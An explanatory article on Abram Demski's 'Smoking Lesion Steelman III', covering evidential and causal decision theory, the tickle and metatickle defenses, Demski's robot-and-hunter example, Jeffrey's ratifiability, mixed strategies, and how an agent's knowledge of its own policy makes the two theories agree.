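# Abram Demski's "Smoking Lesion Steelman III: Revenge of the Tickle Defense"

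## The smoking lesion, the tickle defense and Demski's robots

"Smoking Lesion Steelman III: Revenge of the Tickle Defense" is a short post in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it as the third in a series on the smoking lesion thought experiment. Demski argues that if an agent judges actions by what they are evidence for, and already knows its own policy (the probability that it takes each available action), then the action itself gives it no further evidence about hidden causes. Such an agent nearly always chooses as a purely causal reasoner would, so it smokes in the lesion problem and takes both boxes in many versions of Newcomb's problem.

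The post is on LessWrong, a discussion site. The series began on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a technical board, and MIRI's August 2017 newsletter reported that the first post had just appeared there. The dates of related posts place the third in October 2017, although readers often date it to 2018. The second post is dated 2 October. Demski's *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, which links to all three, is dated 31 October, and MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed it three days later. Demski later gathered the posts into a sequence, *CDT=EDT?*, and traced the project to mid-2017, when Demski began to ask why decision theory should need causality at all.

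### Two ways to compute an expectation

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the action that has the highest expected utility conditional on its taking it. Let s range over the possible states of the world and let U(a, s) be the utility of taking action a in state s. An EDT agent picks the a that maximizes

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s).

Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in 1965. Jordan Howard Sobel stresses in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) that the weights in Jeffrey's average measure evidence, which need not match what the agent believes about causes. Jeffrey also defines a conditional probability as a quotient, P(s | a) = P(s & a) / P(a), which is undefined if the agent is certain not to take the action, because P(a) is then zero. To prevent this, Demski's posts use epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least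 a small probability ε.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, ignoring what the action reveals about its own causes. The formula differs in one place:

C(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · U(a, s).

The operator do(a) sets the action to a by intervention, which cuts the links from the action's causes. If s is an event before the choice, P(s | do(a)) equals P(s) for every action a.

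In the smoking lesion problem, a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. An EDT agent is usually said to abstain, because abstaining is evidence that it doesn't have the lesion. But abstaining doesn't affect whether the agent has the lesion, and most people who hear the story side with CDT.

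Many of them find EDT more convincing in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take the opaque box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in place and that the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains, so it two-boxes. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. A CDT agent defects, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. An EDT agent cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that its copy cooperates too, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

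### The tickle defense

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT had never recommended abstaining. He reasoned that the lesion can only cause smoking through something in the person's mind, an urge or "tickle", which the person can notice before choosing.

In an example with invented numbers, half of people have the lesion. It causes an urge to smoke in 90% of carriers, and 10% of non-carriers also have the urge. Among people with the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. All carriers get cancer, and no one else does. Cancer reduces utility by 100 units, and smoking increases it by 10.

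Begin with an agent who has not looked inward. A carrier smokes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a non-carrier with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Since the two groups are equally large, Bayes' theorem gives 0.74 as the probability of the lesion given smoking and 0.26 as its probability given abstaining. EDT then values smoking at 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining at −26, and the agent abstains. (CDT uses 0.5 in both places, gets −40 against −50, and smokes.)

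If the agent notices the urge, the probability of the lesion rises to 0.9. It stays there whether or not the agent smokes, because among people with the urge, carriers and non-carriers smoke equally often. The urge screens off the action from the lesion, meaning that once the urge is known, learning the action doesn't change the probability of the lesion. Under EDT, smoking is now worth 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining −90, so the agent smokes. An agent who introspects and finds no urge puts the probability of the lesion at 0.1 and also smokes, because smoking is then worth 0 and abstaining −10.

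This depends heavily on the urge carrying all of the lesion's influence. With these payoffs, EDT favours abstaining whenever the probability of the lesion is more than 0.1 higher given smoking than given abstaining, since the cigarette is worth 0.1 × 100. Suppose the lesion also affects smoking slightly, independently of the urge, so that among people who feel the urge, 85% of carriers smoke but only 35% of non-carriers do. The overall rate is still 80%. But given the urge, the probability of the lesion is now about 0.96 for a smoker and 0.68 for an abstainer, so the EDT agent abstains again.

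David Lewis in 1981 and Brian Skyrms in 1982 both rejected the defense, and Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) cites them for the view that such reconciliations fail. They objected mainly that agents may lack the self-knowledge the defense assumes. A person may not notice the urge or may mistake it for something else, and there may be no felt state that plays the role the defense needs. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent would never face the problem if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. He thought this did not rescue EDT, because a theory of rational choice should also guide people who are only partly rational, and EDT would guide them wrongly.

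Eells replied that the defense needs no special sensation, and developed the reply in a 1984 paper on "metatickles". In a person who chooses by deliberating, the lesion can influence the act only by influencing the beliefs and desires from which the person deliberates, which determine which act looks better. So the agent can treat the state of its own deliberation as evidence. The fact that its calculation currently favours abstaining, for example, is a metatickle, and the agent can update on it. Suppose the update leaves the agent with some probability q for the lesion. If the act provides no evidence beyond what the deliberation has already revealed, q is the same for both acts, so smoking is worth 10 − 100q and abstaining −100q, and the calculation now favours smoking. This change is new evidence and may change q again, but q remains the same for both acts, so smoking stays ahead by 10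 and the deliberation settles on it.

This improves on the appeal to the urge, since few deliberators are wholly ignorant of which way they are leaning. But the argument still requires that the agent have access to its own deliberation and that the lesion affect the act only through that deliberation. A lesion problem that Eells could not dissolve would need an agent that deliberates perfectly well but cannot observe its own deliberation, and Demski builds one in his first post.

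### What is wrong with the classic problem

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, from the summer of 2017, takes its title from "steelmanning", the habit of arguing against the best version of a position. Demski wanted to find out whether any problem really requires causal reasoning, because he no longer found the older arguments for CDT convincing. Newcomb's problem originally motivated CDT, but two-boxers leave with less money and face the usual taunt, "Why ain'cha rich?" The taunt doesn't apply to the smoking lesion, where abstaining makes nobody healthier, so the lesion had become the favourite argument for CDT among LessWrong readers.

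Demski thinks the smoking lesion is a bad counterexample to EDT because the problem is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than people without it. An EDT agent is then supposed to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. But if EDT agents abstain whether or not they have the lesion, smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion among them. The correlation may hold among people who choose in some other way, but an agent who knows how it decides has no reason to count itself as one of them.

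The same complaint applies to CDT. A commenter on *tobytrem's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that a CDT agent always smokes in this problem, so the population figures cannot describe CDT agents either. We have to suppose that the lesion can influence the decision procedure itself. But a commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, notes that a lesion that interferes with reasoning may put some strategies out of the agent's reach, which makes it unclear what the question "what should the agent do?" means. Another commenter there asks whether the agent could just check if it enjoys smoking. The reply is that it can only in some versions of the problem, and that people disagree about which version is the real one.

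In a repaired version of the problem, the hidden cause must affect what agents do while they follow EDT, and the agents must be unable to observe it. Demski meets both requirements by making the hidden cause the agent's utility function.

### The robots and the hunter

Each robot has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module represents the world with a probability distribution, plus causal beliefs if the robot runs CDT. The decision module combines this representation with the robot's utility function to compute the value of each action. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function or the decision module's workings, so the robot acts on its desires but can form beliefs about them only by observing its own actions.

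The robots are of two types, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and non-smoke-lovers value it at −1, the cost of getting something to smoke. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys exactly those robots, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this except which serial numbers are on the list, so a robot can't work out its type from its own serial number.

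| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, spared | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Suppose all the robots run EDT with epsilon-exploration. Non-smoke-lovers have no reason to smoke, so they do so only at the exploration rate ε. The smoke-lovers' behavior is harder to work out, because how often they smoke and the evidence that smoking provides depend on each other.

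Neither rarely smoking nor nearly always smoking is a stable policy for smoke-lovers. If they also smoked only at rate ε, smoking would give no evidence about a robot's type. The chance of destruction would be 0.5 either way, so a smoke-lover would value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, and it would start to smoke. If smoke-lovers nearly always smoked, smoking would almost prove that the robot was on the list. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at roughly −90 and abstaining at roughly 0, and it would stop smoking.

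The equilibrium lies between, at the point where smoke-lovers are indifferent. Let them smoke at k times the exploration rate. Since the two types are equally common, the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover, given that it smokes, is kε / (kε + ε) = k / (k + 1). Given that it abstains, the probability is almost exactly 0.5 when ε is small, because nearly every robot of either type abstains. A smoke-lover is indifferent when

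10 − 100 · k / (k + 1) = −50,

that is, when k / (k + 1) = 0.6 and k = 1.5. Smoking lifts the apparent chance of destruction from 0.5 to 0.6, and the extra tenth of a chance of losing 100 cancels the pleasure worth 10. Non-smoke-lovers, at −61 against −50, are content to abstain. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could keep the smoke-lovers at the required rate.

A commenter on the post solved the problem for any proportion n of smoke-lovers and checked the results with a simulation. The same indifference condition gives

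k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

as long as n is below 0.9, which again yields 1.5 at n = 0.5. Above 0.9 the pattern changes, and smoke-lovers smoke with a substantial probability, 10 − 9/n. Abstaining is then hardly reassuring, since almost everyone is on the list. At n = 0.95 they smoke a little more than half the time.

With equal numbers and an exploration rate of 1%, smoke-lovers running EDT smoke 1.5% of the time. The hunter destroys all of them whether or not they smoke, so they average −99.85. A smoke-lover running CDT assigns a 0.5 chance of destruction to both actions, compares −40 for smoking with −50 for not smoking, and smokes. The hunter destroys it too, but it ends at −90. The "why aren't you rich?" argument therefore favors CDT here. The complaint about missing correlations no longer applies, since among these EDT robots smoking is evidence of being a smoke-lover, if only because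 the equilibrium keeps it so.

The tickle defense would solve the problem if the robots could use it. A smoke-lover whose epistemic module saw the decision module assign +10 to smoking would know that it was on the list. Its probability of destruction would then be 1 whatever it did, so it would smoke, because smoking would yield −90 and not smoking −100. Eells's metatickle defense would work equally well, since a robot that could observe which way its calculation leaned would learn its type. Demski banned introspection to rule out both defenses. Demski admits that this is a bad agent design, but says it is not unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time or as a picture of how poorly people know their own values.

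### Whether updateless reasoning helps

Demski approached the example with a rival hypothesis, that every case that seems to need causal reasoning may need only updateless reasoning, in which an agent chooses a whole policy based on its beliefs before any observations. Updateless reasoning corrects much of EDT's apparent misbehaviour, but according to Demski it does not help with the robots. It helps an agent that has been misled by an observation, by moving the choice back to before that observation. The robots have observed nothing that bears on their type, so moving the choice back makes no difference. Choosing the policy "smoke" also reveals as much about a robot's type as smoking does, because the same utility function drives both choices.

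One commenter replied that Demski is right if a policy has to be a self-sufficient program. But if the program may consult the robot's utility function as an oracle, without the robot learning the answer, robots of both types could turn themselves into CDT agents that consult the oracle. Because both types would do the same thing, switching would not reveal a robot's type, and the smoke-lovers would smoke. The commenter conceded that there are also worse equilibria, in which non-smoke-lovers stay with EDT.

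The answer in the thread was that the good equilibrium does not exist. A non-smoke-lover does not know its own type, so it sees an even chance that the oracle will return a taste for smoking and that its successor will then smoke, which it values at −1. It would rather write "smoking is worth −1" directly into the successor. Smoke-lovers have a corresponding reason to write in +10. But writing in a number reveals the robot's type, so the incentive to manage the news returns. The commenter accepted this and reasonably called the setting confusing. Demski's claim still holds, but only for robots that cannot commit to a program without first having a preference about what it contains.

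Another commenter criticized the design itself. If an agent can observe its internal states immediately before it computes its decision, those states are the only causes of the decision. Once they are known, there is no link left for CDT to cut, so CDT and EDT agree. The commenter at first believed that a more natural agent could still separate them, and offered the example of a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent gives it an even chance, and can run a computation that will move the chance to 1% or 99% but subtracts 10 from the payoff. CDT runs the computation, for an expected payoff of 34.5. An EDT agent in the habit of computing first would supposedly reason that if it finds itself attempting the mission, it must have computed 99%, and so it would skip the computation and try. The reply was that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that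 it has not yet run the computation, and that the agent's own exploratory attempts without computing would have gone badly. The commenter withdrew the example, keeping it only to show how badly an agent must be designed before the two theories disagree.

Demski's post had left room for that verdict. The lesson of the robots might apply only to agents that do not know their own utility functions, and the solution would then be to build agents that do, without changing EDT. Or there might be kinds of self-ignorance that no design can remove. Demski half remembered a general idea about these from a paper on CDT, but could no longer find the paper. The idea was that an ideal agent could condition on every input to its decision, which would make EDT and CDT equivalent for that agent. CDT helps agents that cannot do this by cutting exactly the links they would have screened off if they could.

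## From the second post to ratifiability

In the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein objected that CDT, like EDT, has problems when an agent doesn't know its own utility function. Treutlein kept the robots and the hunter but changed the payoffs. A smoke-lover doesn't care whether it lives. Smoking gives it pleasure worth 10 units, then an illness worth −100, so it wants to smoke only if the hunter will destroy it before the illness starts. Non-smoke-lovers never want to smoke.

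| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, spared | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | +10 | −90 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover | −100 | −100 | 0 |

A smoke-lover running CDT thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a smoke-lover. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0, so it abstains. It would smoke only if it were more than 90% sure of being a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover running EDT reasons that no other type of robot would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. It therefore values smoking at +10 and smokes. Since the hunter does destroy it, it gets 10 units, while the CDT robot gets 0. Demski later called this the suicidal smoking lesion.

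The EDT robot's inference depends on smoke-lovers habitually smoking. If both types smoked only at the exploration rate, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and EDT would also calculate −40 and abstain.

Treutlein blamed the way these robots compute expected utility. A smoke-lover allows for the possibility that it is a non-smoke-lover, but it values the outcome in that case with a smoke-lover's utilities, so the calculation depends on its type. If it used each type's own utilities for the case in which it is that type, both types would make the same calculation, and their actions would reveal nothing about which type they are.

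Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the problem as a story about a magic sword. The people of a kingdom are either good or evil, and may not know which. The sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10 to that person, and makes an evil person itch for life. A good person who believes that most people are evil should leave the sword alone, as CDT advises. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it could take that as a sign of being good, but the problem doesn't supply this extra information.

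The story makes CDT's caution look sensible, but a decision to take the sword is also informative, since an evil person has nothing to gain from it. Demski wanted a rule that would use this information without treating the choice as a way to change one's type. The first attempt, for choices between two actions, was to compare each action with its alternative while holding fixed what the action reveals:

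Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(not a)).

In the original robot problem, smoking has a gain of +10 and abstaining −10, so the smoke-lover smokes. Demski thought the rule also worked for the reversed payoffs, with gains of +10 and 0, but Treutlein corrected the second figure. If p is the probability of being a smoke-lover given that one abstains, the gain from abstaining is −10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 100p, which is more than 10 whenever p is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, p is at most about 0.5, so abstaining has a gain of at least about 40 and the rule recommends it. Demski conceded the point and recalled that Jeffrey had proposed something similar.

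### Checking a choice against what it reveals

Demski had almost given up on CDT by the second post, but ended it closer to CDT than expected. Its main example is a football fan who can never remember their favorite team. The fan nearly always buys the right team's merchandise on impulse, loves having it, and would hate to own another team's. Offered mugs for several teams, an EDT agent infers that whichever mug it buys will probably be the right one, so it buys one. A CDT agent ignores the correlation between its choice and its favorite team. With five teams, for instance, it gives each mug a one-in-five chance of being right and buys nothing. Demski concluded that an EDT agent mistakes evidence for influence, while a CDT agent, in rejecting that influence, also discards the evidence.

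Demski's remedy was to update on the action one actually chooses, but not on the alternatives. The idea came from correlated equilibria in game theory, in which an outside source tells each player what to do and no player, having heard the advice, wants to depart from it. In the same way, an agent should still approve of its choice once it has learned what that choice is. If s ranges over states that the action cannot affect, the chosen action a* must satisfy

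Σₛ P(s | a*) · U(a*, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | a*) · U(a, s) for every available action a.

The probabilities on both sides are conditional on a*, so the agent uses everything its choice reveals. Only the action inside the utility function varies, so the comparison between actions is causal. Demski named the rule causal-evidential decision theory.

With the original payoffs, only smoking passes the test for a smoke-lover, because smoking is better by 10 whatever the robot believes about the hunter. With the reversed payoffs, both actions can pass. A smoke-lover that learns it will smoke is almost certain that it is doomed, so it values smoking at 10 and abstaining at 0, and prefers to smoke. If it learns that it will abstain, it assigns a probability of at most about 0.5 to being a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at −40 or less and prefers to abstain. In the football example, buying any of the mugs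 passes, and so does buying none.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

In the third post, Demski recognized the rule as the ratifiability condition, which Jeffrey had introduced in 1983 in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey advised picking the option favored by "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*).

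Jeffrey was trying to correct EDT, because Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the action with the highest conditional expected utility is not always the right one. With the 99% predictor described earlier, an agent that has decided to take one box expects $990,000 but sees that taking both would bring $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to take both expects $11,000 and would get only $10,000 by taking only one, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey therefore used ratifiability to make an evidential agent choose as a causal agent would, whereas Demski came to it while trying to let a causal agent benefit from evidence.

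Jeffrey later came to doubt whether such puzzles are decisions. In *Chapter 4*, a text on decision, he argues that Newcomb problems "seem ill posed as decision problems" because they specify too many probabilities. If the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and 99% of the people whose box it fills are one-boxers, then the probability of one-boxing must be one half. The agent can't become more confident about what it will do without changing one of the 99% figures.

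Jeffrey applies the same analysis to a real smoking lesion. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In Jeffrey's example, a smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the gene. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9, and other smokers with probability 0.5. At first, quitting is better by 1.8 units, because it is evidence against having the gene. But if the smoker became certain of having the gene, continuing would be better by 4.2, and if certain of not having it, by 4.96. Jeffrey thinks this smoker is really trying to discover a decision that is already settled, since the odds of continuing are fixed at 9 to 1 with the gene and 1 to 1 without it.

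### What Skyrms proved

In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) turned Jeffrey's informal idea into the inequality given above. Applying the definition requires a causal judgment about which states the agent's actions can't influence. So ratifiability can bring EDT closer to CDT only by using some of the causal information that CDT uses. Skyrms points out that someone who has that information can find the right action more simply by maximizing causal expected utility.

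Skyrms then proves that an action maximizes causal expected utility at the moment of choice if it remains ratifiable through the last stretch of deliberation, the agent ends up certain to take it, and the probabilities of the states given each action change continuously along the way. Once the agent is certain of the action, conditioning on it changes nothing, so the ratifiability test and the ordinary causal comparison are the same.

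EDT and CDT can still disagree about the alternatives at that moment. In Skyrms's counterexample, a "Nice Demon" always predicts the agent's choice correctly and arranges for it to pay off. Act 1 pays 1 if the demon predicted it, act 2 pays 2 if the demon predicted it, and an act the demon didn't predict pays nothing. The evidential values remain 1 and 2 throughout deliberation, but an agent that settles on either act gives the other a causal value of 0. A coherent agent can't close this gap by coming to doubt the demon. If it started to give a positive probability to a mistake it had considered impossible, a bettor could guarantee it a loss.

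Skyrms also asks what follows if an agent knows in advance that it will maximize causal expected utility and knows how it will break ties. Such an agent is certain that it will choose a ratifiable action. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it therefore gives one-boxing a probability of zero before it deliberates. The conditional expected utility of one-boxing is then undefined, and EDT no longer conflicts with CDT only because EDT cannot compare the two options.

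### Choosing among several equilibria

More than one action can be ratifiable, so an agent needs a way to choose among them. The obvious method is to pick the one with the highest expected value. This works in the reversed lesion problem, since smoking is worth 10 given that the agent smokes and abstaining is worth 0.

Demski's counterexample adds a preference to the reversed problem: smoke-lovers now value being smoke-lovers at −1,000, whatever they do. The new term is the same for both actions, so both remain ratifiable. But a smoke-lover that smokes knows what it is and expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. If smoke-lovers generally abstain, one that abstains still thinks it has an even chance of being a non-smoke-lover, so it expects −500. Choosing by expected value would therefore make it abstain. Yet it is a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it whatever it does, so it ends up with −1,000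 instead of −990. It gives up 10 units to avoid finding out what it is, which is EDT's original mistake, now made in the choice between equilibria.

Demski responded by choosing between equilibria causally, as one would choose between actions. But a causal comparison has to start from some beliefs. If the agent starts from even odds, smoking is 40 units worse than abstaining, so it abstains again. If it first updates on which equilibrium it will choose, it approves of that one. Demski concluded that choosing an equilibrium is the same problem as choosing an action, which an agent can solve only from within some equilibrium. The second post had also considered picking the action with the largest gain over its alternative, but Treutlein's correction to this rule shows that it would favor abstaining too.

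The Nice Demon raises the same difficulty without any self-hatred. Both of its acts are ratifiable. An agent that starts out 90% confident that it will choose act 1 assigns act 1 a causal value of 0.9 and act 2 a value of 0.2. It settles on act 1 and gets 1, although it would have got 2 if it had been disposed to choose act 2. So the agent's expectations can keep it in a bad equilibrium even when it requires its choices to be ratifiable.

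### Mixed strategies when nothing is ratifiable

In other problems, no single action passes the test. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the coins differ. Suppose this player's opponent predicts the choice correctly 80% of the time. If the player decides on heads, the opponent has probably chosen heads too, so tails would be better, and the same reasoning favors heads if the player decides on tails.

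Demski follows game theory in letting the agent choose a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for its actions, and then pick an action at random using those probabilities. In matching pennies, an agent that plays heads and tails with equal probability expects its opponent to be equally likely to have chosen either, so it has no reason to change its mind. Halpern proves that a ratifiable mixed strategy always exists if randomizing carries no penalty and provides no evidence beyond what the actions themselves would provide. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists also use to prove that equilibria exist.

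Halpern shows how much depends on the second condition with an example of a red box and a blue box. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box it expects the agent to leave, and an even mixture is ratifiable. If the predictor fills the red box whenever it foresees that the agent will randomize, an agent that has decided to randomize would rather take the red box. An agent that has decided on either box would still rather have the other, so no decision is ratifiable.

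Even a unique ratifiable option may be a poor choice, as Skyrms pointed out in 1984. Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this with a case in which a person may either open one of two boxes or take one cent and open neither. If a predictor foresees that the person will open neither, it leaves both boxes empty. Taking the cent is the only ratifiable option, although a person who opens either box is sure to get at least a dollar.

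### Joyce's distinction and Plommer's objection

Mixed strategies seem to conflict with the reason for adopting the rule, which was to have the agent update on the action it takes. With a mixed strategy, the agent updates only on the probabilities. Demski found an answer in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher James Joyce, who distinguishes what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do.

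*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) describes a game that illustrates the distinction. A host predicts which of two boxes, A or B, a contestant will open, and puts $100 in the other. Opening A also earns a $10 bonus. A contestant who thinks she is equally likely to open either box values A at $60 and B at $50. If she knows that she chooses what looks best, she should become more confident that she will open A, and therefore that the $100 is in B. Her beliefs settle when she gives herself an 11/20 chance of opening A. She then thinks the $100 is in A with probability 9/20, and values both boxes at $55.

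According to Joyce, CDT requires the contestant to reach these beliefs before she acts, because she can get the information just by thinking. Once she has them, she may open either box. Demski takes from this the idea that deciding means forming a belief about what one will do. That belief has to be in equilibrium, and the action that follows may be any that the belief allows. An agent can therefore know its decision completely without knowing its action.

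Plommer accepts the beliefs but denies that acting at random on them is always rational. He mainly criticizes Arntzenius, who developed "deliberational decision theory" for choices that undermine themselves in this way. Plommer argues that this theory is wrong to value a mixed strategy as the average of the values of its component actions. He compares this to betting on two brothers from an animal shelter, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But someone who agrees to bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog is certain to lose. Averaging the values of the two bets gives the wrong answer because Tom's species determines both which bet is made and whether it wins.

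The contestant is in the same position if the host can foresee which box she will open when she randomizes. The box she opens will never contain the $100, so opening A with probability 11/20 is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. Opening either box outright still has a causal value of $55, so she would regret having chosen the mixture. If she opens A with any probability p between 0 and 1, the mixture is worth 10p, which is less than the value of opening A outright (110 − 100p) or B outright (100p). No option, pure or mixed, is ratifiable. This doesn't contradict Halpern's theorem, which assumes that the result of randomizing is independent of where the money is.

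If the host can foresee only the probabilities, the mixed strategy can be ratifiable. Demski's solution to matching pennies therefore works as long as the opponent can't predict the outcome of the coin toss. If the opponent can predict it, the mixed strategy fails as an action. Joyce's account of what the agent should believe still holds, though, and so does Demski's idea of a decision as a state of belief.

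Plommer admits that this doesn't explain how the contestant ever opens a box. As her hand moves towards A, she becomes more confident that she will open it, and B starts to look better. Either she keeps her equilibrium beliefs until it is too late to change course, which Plommer finds implausible, or she opens A even though she now thinks B is better.

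## What changes when an evidential agent knows its own policy

Joyce required causal agents to know their decision before they act, and the third post's main step is to require the same of evidential agents. Demski imagines an EDT agent that explores with probability ε and already knows its policy when it compares its actions. Its only uncertainty about what it will do is how the random draw will turn out.

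### Why the action stops being evidence

An agent's policy might be to smoke with probability 0.99 and abstain with probability 0.01. A gene, a taste or a line of code may have helped produce these probabilities, but the agent already knows them, and its action depends on nothing else. So if it abstains, it gets no further evidence about what produced the probabilities, just as seeing a coin of known bias land tails is no evidence about who made the coin.

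In symbols, let D be the policy and s any hidden state. If the draw depends only on the policy, then P(a | D, s) = P(a | D), and Bayes' theorem gives P(s | a, D) = P(s | D). The evidential value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | D) · U(a, s).

The weights no longer vary with a. If the states precede the choice, each action's evidential value is also its causal value for an agent that knows D, so EDT and CDT rank the actions alike. Demski describes the same step with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The theories disagreed because the action had a hidden cause, the output of the agent's decision algorithm. The agent has now conditioned on that output.

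The agent already knows how its problem works, so it explores only to keep its conditional probabilities defined. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* points out that only EDT needs this exploration, because CDT can evaluate an intervention that has zero probability.

The policy also has to be ratifiable, since the agent would otherwise abandon it on learning what it was. Demski suggests that an agent might learn its policy by reading its own source code or from long experience of similar choices. Alternatively, its decision rule might search for a ratifiable policy.

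One commenter doubted that exploration supplies the right probabilities. Other people may forgive a random defection but punish a deliberate one, so an agent that learns from its exploratory defections will expect too much forgiveness. Demski agreed, but still suspected that exploration offers some insight into how to reason about actions one doesn't take.

### How this differs from Eells's defense

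Demski calls the result a very strong version of the tickle defense. The post doesn't cite Eells, but the two arguments have the same form. In the formal statement that Khan gives in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, T describes the agent's beliefs and desires, C is the common cause, and A is the act. Eells assumes that

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not C),

so that an agent who knows T learns nothing about C from acting. Demski puts the policy where Eells has T.

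Eells's assumption fails if the common cause also alters the agent's decision rule, so Eells had to argue that an agent may regard any such influence as negligible. Demski doesn't need that argument, because a lesion that altered the decision rule would also alter the policy, and the agent knows its policy. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the urge failed to screen off the lesion, the smoking rates of 85% for carriers and 35% for non-carriers are the agents' own policies. An agent that knows its rate is 85% is certain, before it acts, that it has the lesion. Smoking is then worth −90 and abstaining −100, so it has no reason to abstain.

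The new defense requires that the agent know how its deliberation will end and that the hidden cause affect the action only through the policy. The agent doesn't have to notice a sensation or list its desires.

### The robots once they know their policy

Demski says that policy knowledge screens off the lesion in the robot example but doesn't work through the numbers. The calculation here uses the payoffs from *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. A smoke-lover whose policy is to smoke knows that non-smoke-lovers don't have that policy, so it is sure that the hunter will destroy it, whichever action the draw selects. It compares −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining, and smokes. A non-smoke-lover whose policy is to abstain is equally sure that it is safe. It compares −1 for smoking with 0 for abstaining, and abstains.

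Smoke-lovers have no other stable policy, because smoking scores 10 more than not smoking regardless of the chance of destruction a policy implies. The old equilibrium, in which smoke-lovers smoked at 1.5 times the exploration rate, no longer holds because a robot that knew it smoked at that rate would know its type. With an exploration rate of 1%, smoke-lovers now average −90.1, compared with −99.85 before.

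This result doesn't solve the first post's problem, because the third post drops the assumption of self-ignorance. A robot that knows its policy can use it to infer its utility function. A robot that can't find out its policy stays in the old equilibrium, and Lewis's complaint about agents with poor self-knowledge still applies to it.

### Copies and predictors that read only the policy

The knowledge that lets the agent smoke also removes the correlations that people usually praise EDT for using. Consider a prisoner's dilemma between two copies that share a policy but use different random bits. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the policy is to cooperate with probability c, each copy expects the other to cooperate with probability c whatever it does. Cooperating has an expected value of 3c and defecting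 1 + 4c, so defecting is always better. The copies settle on defection and get about 1 each, whereas EDT agents without policy knowledge would have cooperated and got 3 each.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can read the agent's policy but can't foresee the draw. An agent that knows its policy is to take one box also knows that the opaque box is full. It expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,001,000 from taking both, so it abandons the policy. An agent that knows its policy is to take both boxes also knows that the opaque box is empty. It expects $1,000 from taking both and nothing from taking only the opaque box, so it keeps the policy. Two-boxing is therefore the only stable policy, and it earns $1,000.

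Demski still thought agents would need something like updateless reasoning, and didn't present the argument as solving every problem. An agent that chose its policy before the prediction, knowing the predictor would read that policy, would choose to one-box.

### How much foresight restores the disagreement

Demski says that EDT now acts as CDT advises in all but the most extreme cases, where predictors are perfect. This overstates the result. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual draw with probability r and otherwise predicts from the policy alone. Let f be the probability that it fills the opaque box when it predicts from the policy. Then

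V(one box) = 1,000,000 · [r + (1 − r)f]

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 · (1 − r)f + 1,000.

The terms containing f cancel, and one-boxing is ahead by 1,000,000r − 1,000. An EDT agent that knows its policy therefore takes one box whenever r exceeds 0.001. For example, it one-boxes against a predictor that foresees only one draw in 500, while a CDT agent takes both boxes.

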